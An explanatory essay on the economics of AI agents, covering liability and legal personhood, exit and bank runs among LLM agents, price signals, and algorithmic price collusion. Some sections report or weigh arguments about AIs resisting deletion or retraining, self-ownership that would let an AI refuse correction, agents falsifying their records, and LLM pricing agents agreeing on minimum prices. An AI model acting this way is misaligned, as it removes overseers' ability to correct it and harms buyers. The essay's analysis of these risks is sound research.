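Whether other parties keep a reliable record of an agent's conduct matters more than the operator's ability to wipe the agent's memory. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify such records. They cite a model by the economist Harry Pei in which players can manipulate their records. Cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players but sometimes survives among those with medium-length lives. Permanent records also have drawbacks. An agent that once broke a contract by accident might never find work again, and customers might concentrate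 on a few agents with long, good records even if newer ones are better.

An AI agent usually owns nothing a court could take, and switching it off is a penalty only if it has goals it could no longer pursue. But its principal normally has a legal name, a bank account and a reputation. An agent without any of these can still be a safe trading partner if its principal is legally liable for what it does.

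### A liable principal or a liable agent

Hadfield and Koh describe two legal routes. The first is to require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that is liable for everything it does. This would supply both the identity and the assets that agents lack. But the law seldom holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and even strict liability for defective products has exceptions. A principal is generally bound by what a human agent does only within the agent's actual or apparent authority. If an AI agent is told to go and make $1 million, it is hard to say where its authority ends, and Hadfield and Koh doubt that users will have reliable ways to limit what their agents do.

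Some agents may also have no principal to register. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be nobody to sue, especially if volunteers around the world wrote its code.

The second route is to make the agent itself a legal person that can own assets, sue and be sued. This does not require a view on whether AI is conscious. As *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) points out, corporations, trusts and states have legal standing without consciousness. Leibo and colleagues add the example of ships. Because shipowners are often far away or hidden behind shell companies, maritime law allows a claimant to sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it to pay the judgment. Leibo and colleagues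 suggest that a court could likewise seize an agent's working capital or "arrest" its software.

They also argue that the rights and duties of personhood can be assigned separately. Ostrom and the political scientist Edella Schlager had shown that property consists of separable rights, so someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. Similarly, a legislature could enable an AI agent to sign contracts and pay damages without giving it a vote.

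The comparison with ships is imperfect because an operator can keep running other copies of an agent's software after one is seized, and so may lose almost nothing. Most of the deterrence therefore has to come from the threat of losing the agent's money, and the agent may have too little. Suppose an agent with 5,000 in assets can save 100 by taking a shortcut that has a 1% chance of causing 1,000,000 in damage. The expected harm is 10,000, but the agent can lose at most 5,000, so its expected loss is only 50 and the shortcut is profitable. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Companies could exploit it by giving their riskiest work to agents with hardly any money. Compulsory insurance or minimum capital would reduce the problem, but someone would have to estimate how much damage each agent could do.

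### Present law on contracts made by software

Present law is much closer to the first route. Nearly every U.S. state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets electronic agents form a contract even if no human knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 has a similar rule, provided that the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

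The United Nations' trade-law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), has published a Model Law on Automated Contracting that countries can adopt. It attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. This holds even if the result is unexpected. To identify the user, a court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefited. The accompanying guide describes such systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality".

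Under an optional article, the other party may not rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. For example, if an agent orders 5,000 chairs for an office of ten people, the seller probably could not hold the buyer to the order. The article would give the buyer less protection against an order for 15 chairs, since the seller would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

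UNCITRAL separates whose action it was from who must pay for any harm, and leaves the question of liability to other law. California's AB 316 addresses part of that question. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still contest whether the harm was foreseeable, so the difficulty that Hadfield and Koh identified remains. Idaho and Utah have closed off the second route, legal personhood for AI, by passing laws against it.

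An AI agent may need more than its principal's permission to do business. In March 2026, a federal judge in California provisionally barred the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent in Amazon customers' accounts. The judge found that the agent probably had the customers' permission but lacked Amazon's. An appeals court soon suspended the order.

### The case for giving AI systems rights

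Salib and Goldstein favour AI rights for a different reason from most supporters of legal personhood. They are concerned with future AI systems that match human abilities and pursue goals of their own, and they argue that contract, property and tort rights for such systems would make humans safer. (Tort rights allow someone to sue over wrongful harm.)

Under present law, an AI system's owner may delete or retrain it if its goals turn out to be wrong. Salib and Goldstein infer that a capable system would try to prevent this, and that threats of punishment would not deter it because it would have nothing to lose. In their model, humans and AIs each get a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked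 than if both did.

A right not to be deleted would not reliably prevent humans and AIs from attacking each other. It would benefit AIs at humans' expense, so AIs would have reason to doubt that humans would keep respecting it. A treaty against attacking would not be credible either, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. If each side could gain 5,000 by attacking but gains 3 from each such deal, then both gain more from 1,667 deals than from an attack.

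This calculation treats future gains as equal to present ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean more deals were needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/0.001 = 3,000, and attacking is still more profitable. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, the discount must be below 0.06% per deal. Fast enough trade could meet this condition, since little time would pass between deals. The argument therefore depends on how much humans and AIs can gain from trade each year compared with what either could seize.

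Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even when trade is worth more than conflict, peace requires each side to expect it from the other. If one side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack. They think legal rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that humans may eventually have little to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply with the principle of comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than humans at everything may do best to spend its time on its most valuable work and pay humans for the rest. They admit the rights would do little good if this advantage ran out. The principle also does not guarantee that humans would earn enough to live on.

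Rights could also make AIs powerful enough to win a conflict. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI able to win would still prefer trade if trade were worth more. They would let AIs keep their rights only if the AIs did not use their wealth to become more dangerous, and they advise against rights to reproduce, self-improve or have general privacy. But their basic model fixes the reward for attacking at 5,000. That reward would grow along with the gains from trade if wealth made an AI more likely to win or reduced its losses in a fight.

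The forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom* builds on their proposal and includes self-ownership among the rights AIs might receive, though it concedes that this appears risky. An AI that owned itself could refuse retraining, which is one of the main ways developers correct faults. Supporters of this right therefore need another way to ensure that the AI's goals are acceptable.

The historical evidence is encouraging but indirect. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In these cases, neither side could copy itself or expect to outgrow the other within a few years. The argument also has little bearing on today's shopping and negotiating agents, whose principals already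 have legal rights and something to lose.

### Registries, payments and escrow

Hadfield and Koh's September 2025 survey of the field described identity and registration systems for AI agents as missing. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino had found that online services assumed a human customer who could fill in forms, enter card details and read a code sent to a phone. Several partial substitutes now exist.

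Payment companies mostly link the agent to its principal. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed "mandates" to record what a user has authorized an agent to buy. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced the following month, helps shops distinguish approved agents from malicious bots. These systems can help establish who authorized a purchase, but they do not determine who is liable when an agent misreads its instructions.

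Other systems give the agent a reputation of its own. ERC-8004, an Ethereum blockchain standard in use since January 2026, provides registries for agents' identities, customers' feedback and checks on the agents' work. Anyone can register an agent, and the specification warns that people may create fake identities to inflate a reputation. An owner can also transfer an agent's identity. Hadfield and Koh ask whether agents should be able to trade their records. An owner who plans to sell has a reason to keep the record clean, but a fraudster could buy a good reputation to exploit it.

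An agent with no track record can offer a deposit that it forfeits if it is caught cheating. The deposit must be larger than the gain from cheating because some cheating goes unnoticed. If customers detect half of all cases, the deposit must be at least twice the gain.

Escrow protects the buyer's money more directly. A third party, or a program on a blockchain, holds the payment until the seller delivers. This works well when a computer can verify delivery, as with the transfer of a digital token. If the product is a legal brief or a market forecast, someone has to judge whether it is good enough, and the buyer and seller must be able to trust that judge.

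## Exit: leaving as discipline and leaving as a run

People who cannot sue a bad trading partner may still be able to leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses when a firm or other organization gets worse. *Exit* means leaving, as a customer does by shopping elsewhere. *Voice* means staying and pressing for change, for example by complaining or voting. Defenders of markets praise the freedom to leave, mostly with good reason, but leaving can also do harm, as it does in a bank run.

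### How the threat of leaving works

Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers and earns 10 from each. By lowering its quality it could earn 11 from each, which would raise its profit from 10,000 to 11,000 if everyone stayed. But if 91 customers leave, the profit falls to 9,999 and the change does not pay. A small number of alert customers can therefore protect the others, including those who never check quality.

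For this to work, customers must notice bad treatment, have an alternative and be able to switch easily. Suppose half of the 1,000 notice the decline, half of those know of a better shop, and a third of those think moving is worth the trouble. Then only 83 leave, and the shop gains more than it loses. The alternative must also actually be better. Hirschman pointed out that if all the shops decline together, each may pick up the others' unhappy customers, and none loses business.

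Employers and governments face similar pressure. Lowenstein (2025) notes in an essay on Hirschman that how much a boss must do to keep staff from quitting depends partly on how loyal the staff are. In politics, exit mostly works by strengthening voice. Policy Options explains that complaints about a government carry more weight if the people complaining might change parties, refuse to vote or emigrate.

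Exit can also weaken voice. When wealthier parents move their children to private schools, Lowenstein writes, the public schools lose some of their most influential critics. *Exit strategies*, in strategy+business, quotes Hirschman's remark that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into voluntary exile. Hirschman valued loyalty because it keeps critics from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives them time to complain and the organization time to improve.

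### Leaving an agent or its platform

AI agents could make it much easier to leave a seller, since they can handle chores such as changing phone companies or comparing insurance policies. But people then need to be able to leave the agent too. In *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, LaMontagne reports that MIT researchers distinguish two kinds of agent. A "bring-your-own" agent belongs to the user, who can take it from one shop to another. A "bowling-shoe" agent is provided by the shopping platform, like the shoes a bowling alley rents out. It is convenient and works well on that platform, but it may never mention a competitor's product.

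A bowling-shoe agent, which a platform supplies to its users, weakens all the requirements for exit. Users see only what the agent shows them, so they are unlikely to notice a better offer elsewhere. Replacing the agent may mean leaving the platform, and users may not be able to take what the agent has learned about them.

People can become tied to their own agents too. Suppose a user would have to teach a new agent their tastes and link it to their accounts, and would pay $200 to avoid the effort. The current agent's provider can then make its service worth almost $200 less to that user in total without losing them, even if they notice every change. A standard way to export preferences would reduce that amount.

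Bringing an agent is useful only if platforms let it in. In August 2026, an appeals court lifted the ban on Perplexity's shopping agent at Amazon, which it had earlier suspended. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court considered the user, not Perplexity, to have accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the anti-hacking laws it had relied on. The court also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). But the ruling did not oblige Amazon to admit every agent. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that in September, Amazon blocked Meta's AI, Muse, from its store and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

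In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild expects platforms to have a strong motive for such restrictions. If agents could talk freely across the internet, consumers and businesses would need large intermediaries less. A platform that limits which agents can communicate keeps switching costs high and retains its customers. Rothschild grants that closed platforms also reduce users' risks by controlling who gets in.

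This argument is about incentives, and in the Amazon dispute one large platform is acting as the argument predicts. Neither is evidence of how many people would change agents if they could. Peyman Shahidi, one of the MIT researchers, told LaMontagne that either kind of agent could come to dominate, but that firms and regulators are making the relevant decisions now and these will be "hard to reverse once defaults are set".

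### Leaving when everyone else delegates

A whole society will find it harder to opt out of AI agents once its rivals depend on them. Suppose each of ten competing firms can gain 10 by handing its decisions to agents, but each firm that does so creates a risk that costs every firm 2, including itself. Delegating leaves a firm 8 better off whatever the others do. If all ten delegate, each ends up with 10 − 20 = −10. A firm that then opts out alone gets −18, because it gives up the gain and still bears the risk from the other nine.

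Countries could be in the same position. Hirschman noticed that parents who leave the public school system still have to live among the people it educates. Germany closed its last nuclear power plants in 2023, but an accident at a French plant near the border could still harm Germans. Likewise, a country that kept AI agents out of its own financial firms would still trade at prices that other countries' agents had helped to set.

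The ten firms would all be better off if they stopped together, but that would take a law or an agreement, and a way to check compliance. In Hirschman's terms, they would have to use voice because exit no longer worked. They would also need people who could still do the work, and such people become scarcer the longer everyone delegates. Hadfield and Koh describe the future shape of the agent economy as a design choice. That seems right for societies acting together, but a single firm or small country may have little choice.

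### How leaving can ruin a sound bank

In all these cases, leaving is too hard or achieves too little. Bank runs have the opposite problem. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed how a run can destroy an otherwise healthy bank. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) illustrated the model with numerical examples.

One hundred people each deposit $1 in a bank, which invests the money in projects. Each dollar invested returns $2 if the bank waits for the projects to finish, but only $1 if it sells early. Everyone knows that 25 depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to those who withdraw early and about $1.81 to those who wait. Cautious people prefer this to investing on their own, which would leave them with only $1 if they needed the money early.

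If only those 25 withdraw, the bank sells $32 worth of projects to pay them. The remaining $68 grows to $136, which is enough to pay $1.81 to each of the other 75. But if a share *f* of all depositors withdraw early, each person who waits gets

2(1 − 1.28*f*)/(1 − *f*).

When *f* is 0.6, waiting pays only $1.16, which is less than withdrawing pays. The two are equal when *f* is 0.5625, so anyone who expects more than 56 of the 100 depositors to withdraw does better to withdraw too. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank runs out of money after paying 78 people, and the depositors get $100 between them instead of the $168 they could have had.

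Both outcomes are stable. If depositors expect calm, they have no reason to run, and if they expect a run, they have every reason to join it. Diamond notes that a newspaper story about a bank's troubles could start a run even among readers who know it is false, since they may expect others to act on it. (AI agents built on similar models might all react to the story in the same way.)

Bank deposits meet the requirements for effective exit almost perfectly, because cash is a good alternative, withdrawing it costs nothing and depositors watch for signs of trouble. But a depositor who leaves early takes money from a pool that the others share, and makes the bank sell projects for half of what they would have been worth. A customer who leaves a shop doesn't make its goods any worse for others. Each depositor's departure gives the next more reason to go, as with the stars and zeros in Schelling's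 model.

Diamond discusses two ways to prevent bank runs. A bank can announce that it will stop paying after 25 withdrawals. Depositors who can wait then know that their $1.81 is safe, so they don't run and the bank never has to stop paying. But if the number of people who really need money varies from year to year, some of them will be unable to withdraw it when that number exceeds 25. A government can instead insure deposits, and its promise is credible because it can raise taxes to pay. Insurance lets everyone who needs money withdraw it, but it may encourage banks to take more risk if regulation is poor.

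Charles Calomiris and Charles Kahn argued in 1991 that depositors' power to withdraw at any time deters bankers from misusing their money. A rule that abolished quick withdrawals would prevent runs but also remove this discipline.

### Runs among AI agents

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested whether AI agents cause such failures. It used a simulation called FRAIL to test seven language models: two GPT models and one each from the Claude, DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax families. Each model played each of three situations five times.

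- **Bank run.** Fifteen depositors decide over twelve rounds whether to withdraw. Withdrawing pays 1 per unit deposited, and staying to the end pays 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank must sell assets at a discount to pay most withdrawals, and it becomes insolvent once depositors have taken out about 8.5 of the 15 units.
- **Debt rollover.** Eight lenders have loans to one borrower that come due at different times over seven rounds. Each lender can demand repayment or renew the loan. The borrower has little cash, and none of its assets mature before round four.
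- **Crowdfunding.** Fifteen backers can each pledge one unit to a project that needs 14. Money that they hold back earns interest, so each would rather let the others pledge first.

Agents could not communicate, and they saw the overall finances one round late. Nobody told them to destabilize anything, and in every situation they could have reached the good outcome if enough of them had cooperated. Still, 77% of the bank-run episodes and 83% of the debt-rollover episodes ended in failure. In crowdfunding, where backers get their money back if the project does not launch, 23% of episodes failed.

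With four of the seven models, the bank failed every time. The DeepSeek model saved it every time but defaulted in every debt-rollover episode, so success in one situation did not guarantee success in another. Of the 29 defaults in debt rollover, 26 happened before the borrower's first assets matured.

Fu and colleagues then let agents make commitments, which the software enforced:

- In *compensated commitments*, the bank, borrower or project founder offers to pay participants who promise to stay. It pays only if it succeeds.
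- In *centralized agreements*, it asks for the same promise without paying. A participant who signs can leave after giving one round's notice.
- In *participant-led coalitions*, depositors, lenders or backers organize themselves. Members can see how much the group has committed and can vote to tell outsiders. They must give notice before leaving and cannot rejoin.

Each commitment scheme reduced failures in all three situations:

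| Share of episodes that failed | No commitments | Compensated | Centralized | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Debt rollover | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

Paying participants worked less well than one might expect in the two situations where they could run. The promised payments added to what the bank or borrower owed, which brought it closer to insolvency. How soon agents committed seemed to matter most. When more than 45% of agents had committed within three rounds, 82% of episodes succeeded, compared with 37% when at most 10% had. Coalitions did not help every model. The bank failed in nine of the ten episodes that the two GPT models played with coalitions.

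These percentages are not forecasts for real banks, because Fu and colleagues deliberately set the finances near the point where small changes in behaviour decide the outcome. They also tested four of the models under easier conditions, and the bank still survived only 3 of 20 episodes. Every role in an episode ran on the same model, so we cannot tell from the results how a mixed population would behave. With only five episodes per model, a model that failed every time might still have a true success rate as high as 43%.

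The design of the bank game may also have encouraged runs. The instructions included a reminder that heavy withdrawals may be a sign of risk. Agents reported a probability of withdrawing, and the software then used it to decide at random whether they withdrew, so small doubts could add up over the rounds. If every depositor reported 7% in every round, about 58% would have left by the end of round twelve, which is enough to make the bank fail. This cannot fully explain the runs, because without commitments the average reported probability climbed towards 53%. But a version in which agents chose directly whether to stay might well have produced fewer failures.

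The commitment schemes prevented agents from breaking promises or lying about how much the group had committed, which real schemes may not do. Agents in these schemes also got some information sooner than agents without a scheme, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the promises from the effect of the earlier information.

### Which exits to protect and which to slow

Leaving is usually worth protecting when it costs the badly behaved party money and does little harm to those who stay. Leaving a shopping agent or a platform meets both conditions. Rules that let users export their preferences, or that require platforms to admit outside agents that identify themselves, would make leaving more effective. A platform does become less useful as people leave, since fewer buyers attract fewer sellers, but this decline is normally slow enough for the platform to improve its service. A bank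 may have only hours to respond. Depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on a single day in March 2023.

Exit needs some restraint when people hold claims on a shared pool that cannot pay everyone at once. Such claims include bank deposits and short-term loans, and would include shares in any fund that lets AI agents withdraw their principals' money on demand. The restraint can be mild, such as a notice period or a daily withdrawal limit, but people should agree to it before a panic starts. If a fund introduces a limit during a panic, people with money in other funds have a reason to withdraw it before those funds do the same.

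People who cannot leave quickly need voice more. FRAIL's coalitions gave members some voice and let them see one another's commitments. A notice period can also partly substitute for loyalty, which in Hirschman's account delays exit, and which a software agent will not feel towards a bank unless someone designs it to. The notice period should be short, though, because a bank whose depositors can never leave has little reason to treat them well.

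## Price feedback: whether agents send and answer price signals

People who think something costs too much can buy less of it without leaving the market or complaining. If enough of them buy less, the price falls and sellers learn that they misjudged demand. Much of the case for markets rests on this feedback, because it corrects mistakes that no central office would have the information to notice.

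### How a price ends a shortage

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) imagined that tin had become scarcer, either because somebody had found a new use for it or because a source of supply had disappeared. Most users never learn the cause. They see only that tin has become more expensive, so they use less of it.

Suppose users buy 100 − 4*p* tonnes a week at a price of *p*, and mines produce 6*p*. The market clears at a price of 10, with 60 tonnes sold. Then a mine that produces 20 tonnes a week closes, so the others supply 6*p* − 20 and the price rises to 12. At that price, the other mines produce 12 tonnes more and users buy 8 tonnes less, which together make up for the lost 20.

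Price feedback works only if prices reflect what people know and want, and people respond to them. Suppose half of the tin users use buying agents that keep ordering the same 30 tonnes whatever the price. The price then has to rise to 12.5, and the other users give up 5 tonnes instead of 4. If every user and every mine ignored the price, raising it would not end the shortage.

### Getting people's knowledge into prices

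Hayek's *knowledge problem* is that no planner can gather the facts a good plan would need, because they are scattered among millions of people, they keep changing, and many are hard to put into words. Prices avoid this problem because they let people act on what they know without explaining it to anybody. But someone who hands their shopping to an AI agent has to explain what they know to the agent.

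In *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions*, the economist Lynne Kiesling summarizes a 2026 paper she wrote with the philosopher Brennan McDavid and the engineer David Chassin. They argue that AI agents do not solve the knowledge problem but move it into the relationship between a person and their agent. Their test case is an electricity market in which thermostats, car batteries and water heaters bid for power on their owners' behalf. A water heater might bid 30 cents a unit when the tank is cold and 10 cents when it is nearly hot, and it runs if its bid is at least the market price. That price reflects the owners' wishes only as far as the devices' settings do. If an owner expecting guests would pay 50 cents, the heater still bids according to its settings, and the market price does not reflect the owner's greater need.

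Kiesling adds that people often discover what they want only when they see what they got. They therefore need to be able to correct an agent and try again.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much an agent can learn about a person's tastes from a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted for about five minutes with Anthropic's model, Claude, about what they liked to read. An agent then traded for a book on each person's behalf. Participants also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for such a short chat. It also found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about people, and less because of how they traded.

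Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, sees a similar limit in market design generally. The main constraint in earlier markets was traders' rationality, then speed, then control over the order of transactions. Now it is how many aspects of their preferences participants can report.

### Prices that depend on whose agent is better

An earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), had agents trade goods that people owned. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents, each with a budget of $100, then negotiated over the office's messaging system and could not consult anyone before agreeing to a deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods. One participant received the same model of snowboard he already had, which a slightly longer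 interview might have prevented.

That market used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. Anthropic also ran three markets whose deals did not count, and in two of them each person had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are large compared with the median price of $12. In one case, the same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The bike was equally scarce in both markets, so the $27 difference gave no information about it.

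The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Participants had seen the results of all four markets, yet they gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both parties. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

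This weakens the usual correction, because people who don't notice a bad price have no reason to change agents. But the participants were volunteers from one company trading household items with colleagues, and a couple of dollars is easy to overlook. A business that buys the same part every week would be more likely to notice the difference.

The instructions people gave their agents mattered less than which model the agents used. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. The agents passed on the figures people gave them, but the requested bargaining style had no significant effect on prices.

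### Whether trade between agents discovers anything

Austrian school economists, including Hayek, emphasize that markets discover new information as well as pass on what people already know. Mises Wire's *When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies* argues that agents cannot discover new information because each has a preset objective, so the price two agents reach was already implicit in their instructions. In its example, a person who pays $12 to avoid walking to another shop reveals something that no program could have extracted beforehand. Similarly, neither an entrepreneur with a new product nor its future buyers know what it is worth. The essay concludes that an economy of agents would resemble central planning, with people setting objectives as planners set targets.

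But something can be implicit in scattered facts without anyone knowing it. The tin price of 12 was implicit in the circumstances of every user and every mine, yet finding it took a market. Hayek objected that planners could not bring such facts together, which agents with separate instructions don't have to do. When an Opus agent in Project Deal offered a lab-grown ruby for $60, competing bids raised the price to $65, so the seller's agent learned that its first price had been too low. This way of finding prices was not very reliable, since the same ruby fetched only $35 when a Haiku agent sold it. The agents' objectives can also change, because people who dislike what an agent buys can change its instructions.

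Mises Wire also points to online advertising, where software has long done both buying and selling. It says fraud consumes 20% to 30% of spending. Advertisers wanted human attention but paid for clicks, which bots can fake. People buying the same clicks by hand could have made the same mistake, so the example mainly shows the danger of paying for something that is hard to verify.

The Austrian argument is stronger about what people stop learning when they no longer shop for themselves. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* models a related loss. In the model, people who work out what suits their own situation also add a little to shared general knowledge. When an agent's advice replaces some of that work, each person may decide well for now while the shared knowledge grows more slowly or shrinks.

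Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI can record local knowledge that people previously could not put into words. Agents could then use more of it in their bids. But recorded knowledge can also be sent to a head office, which would weaken Hayek's case against central control.

Agents may also exchange information that a price cannot convey, such as whether two strangers would enjoy having lunch together. Cosmos Institute's *The Division of Judgment* describes a gathering of 500 people whose agents propose meetings and strike small bargains for them.

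### A town where prices hardly moved

Even an accurate price has no effect if nobody responds to it. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 language-model agents. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses whose prices and wages they could change. The software tracked every rupee for two simulated weeks.

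Regmi and colleagues compared runs in which a tourist arrived every two hours on average with runs in which six arrived every hour. With twelve times as many arrivals, one would expect busy restaurants to raise prices and compete for staff.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that made a sale | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
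| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Share of menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | no clear change |

Wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20% because the extra money stayed with the businesses. Only about a dozen of the 3,981 items on the town's menus changed price in a typical run. When 20 agents received a grant of 5,000 rupees each, they still held 96.7% of it 13 days later. Regmi and colleagues estimate that the agents spent 3% to 4% of the grant, whereas human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

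The town's results may not generalize. Each setting had at most nine usable runs, and the agents used small models. Replacing the main model, which had 27 billion parameters, with another small one changed every outcome Regmi and colleagues measured, so a stronger model might behave differently. The simulation also began with complete menus that stayed in force unless an owner changed them. Agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times in some 28,000 actions per run, and Regmi and colleagues could not separate the effect of agents neglecting the tool from the stickiness built into the simulation. They suggest that reminding owners they can raise wages might restore the missing response, but they did not test this.

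The repricing figure may also exaggerate how much the agents neglected prices. There were 735 businesses with priced menus and only 100 agents, some of whom owned nothing. Unless each owner had several businesses, no agent could change the prices of most menu items. There was also no comparison with human owners, who don't often change menu prices within two weeks either.

In Project Deal, where haggling was the whole task, agents adjusted their offers readily. In the town, setting prices was one of 19 available actions, and nothing prompted the agents to take it. This failure looks fairly easy to fix, because a shopkeeper who uses an agent can tell it to review prices every morning.

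A simulation by Imas and Krishnan, which Kiesling describes, supports this reading. When everybody used agents, congestion reduced welfare by 88%, and the agents did not develop a price system on their own. They could respond to a price, though, and most of the loss disappeared once the researchers introduced one.

### High prices without scarcity

Sellers can also distort the signal by raising prices together, which makes buyers economize on something that is not scarce. Competition law generally forbids sellers from agreeing to do this, but pricing software may do it without an agreement.

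Suppose two sellers have no production costs, and each sells 12 − 2*p* + *r* units a week, where *p* is its own price and *r* is its rival's. If each chooses its best price given the other's, both charge 4 and earn 32 a week. If both charge 6, each earns 36. But a seller whose rival charges 6 can earn 40.5 by cutting its price to 4.5, so the high price is unlikely to last unless something deters the cut, such as the threat of retaliation. If the rival responds by charging 4 for two weeks, the seller gains 4.5 in the week it cuts its price but loses at least 8 over the next two.

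In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that fairly simple software can learn such a strategy. Their simulated sellers used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how well each action pays in each situation and increasingly chooses the best one. As *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) explains, the programs learned only from their own past profits, yet their prices settled above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, the other punished it, although nobody had programmed them to retaliate, and then both returned to the high price.

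There is also evidence from real markets. In local German petrol markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. If the software had only helped stations judge demand, a single adopter should have benefited too. The pattern suggests that the programs' responses to each other raised prices, although it does not show what those responses were.

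Fish and colleagues, as summarized in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), point out that Q-learning programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models can start from ordinary written instructions. Fish and colleagues tested them as pricing agents and found that they could reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

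Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reported a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price of 10 and were each told to maximize their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

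The private agreements were plainly collusion. Matching prices are harder to interpret, because sellers with identical costs would also match if competition drove their prices down to cost. Anthropic describes the matching as collusion too, but a shared price well above 10 and retaliation against any agent that undercut it would be stronger evidence.

### Collusion or poor trading

Some economists think that many of these high prices are mistakes. The two sellers in the example could both arrive at 6 without any threat of retaliation. Suppose their prices have always moved up and down together. A seller that leaves its rival's price out of its analysis will then see its sales follow 12 − *p* and conclude that 6 is the best price. In fact, it would lose two customers for each price rise of 1 if its rival's price stayed the same. If both sellers make this mistake, they charge the price that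 a cartel would have chosen. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies high prices caused by similar errors in estimating demand, and uses a model of the American apartment rental market as a more realistic test.

A Q-learning program can make a related error if it stops experimenting too soon. It may settle on a high price only because it has not yet learned that undercutting would be more profitable.

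Forcing one seller to cut its price for a week can help distinguish collusion from error. A colluding rival retaliates and later returns to the high price. If the rival's high price was a mistake, it may still change as new sales figures come in, but not as part of a strategy of retaliation and return. Calvano and colleagues' programs responded like colluders, which is the best evidence that their high prices were not just errors.

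Some high prices fit neither explanation. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize* describes a 2025 result by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues in which one seller uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which does about as well over time as the best single price would have done in hindsight. If a second seller then chooses prices that are profitable against that algorithm, both sellers' prices end up above the competitive level. Brown and MacKay found in 2023 that all sellers' prices can rise when one has faster pricing technology than the others. A slower seller has little reason to cut its price if its rival can match the cut almost at once.

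Buyers overpay in all these cases. Better agents should tend to remove mistakes like the one in the example, because a seller that discovers the mistake can raise its profit from 36 to 40.5. But retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable even for a seller that understands the market perfectly, so better agents may make collusion more stable and establish it faster.

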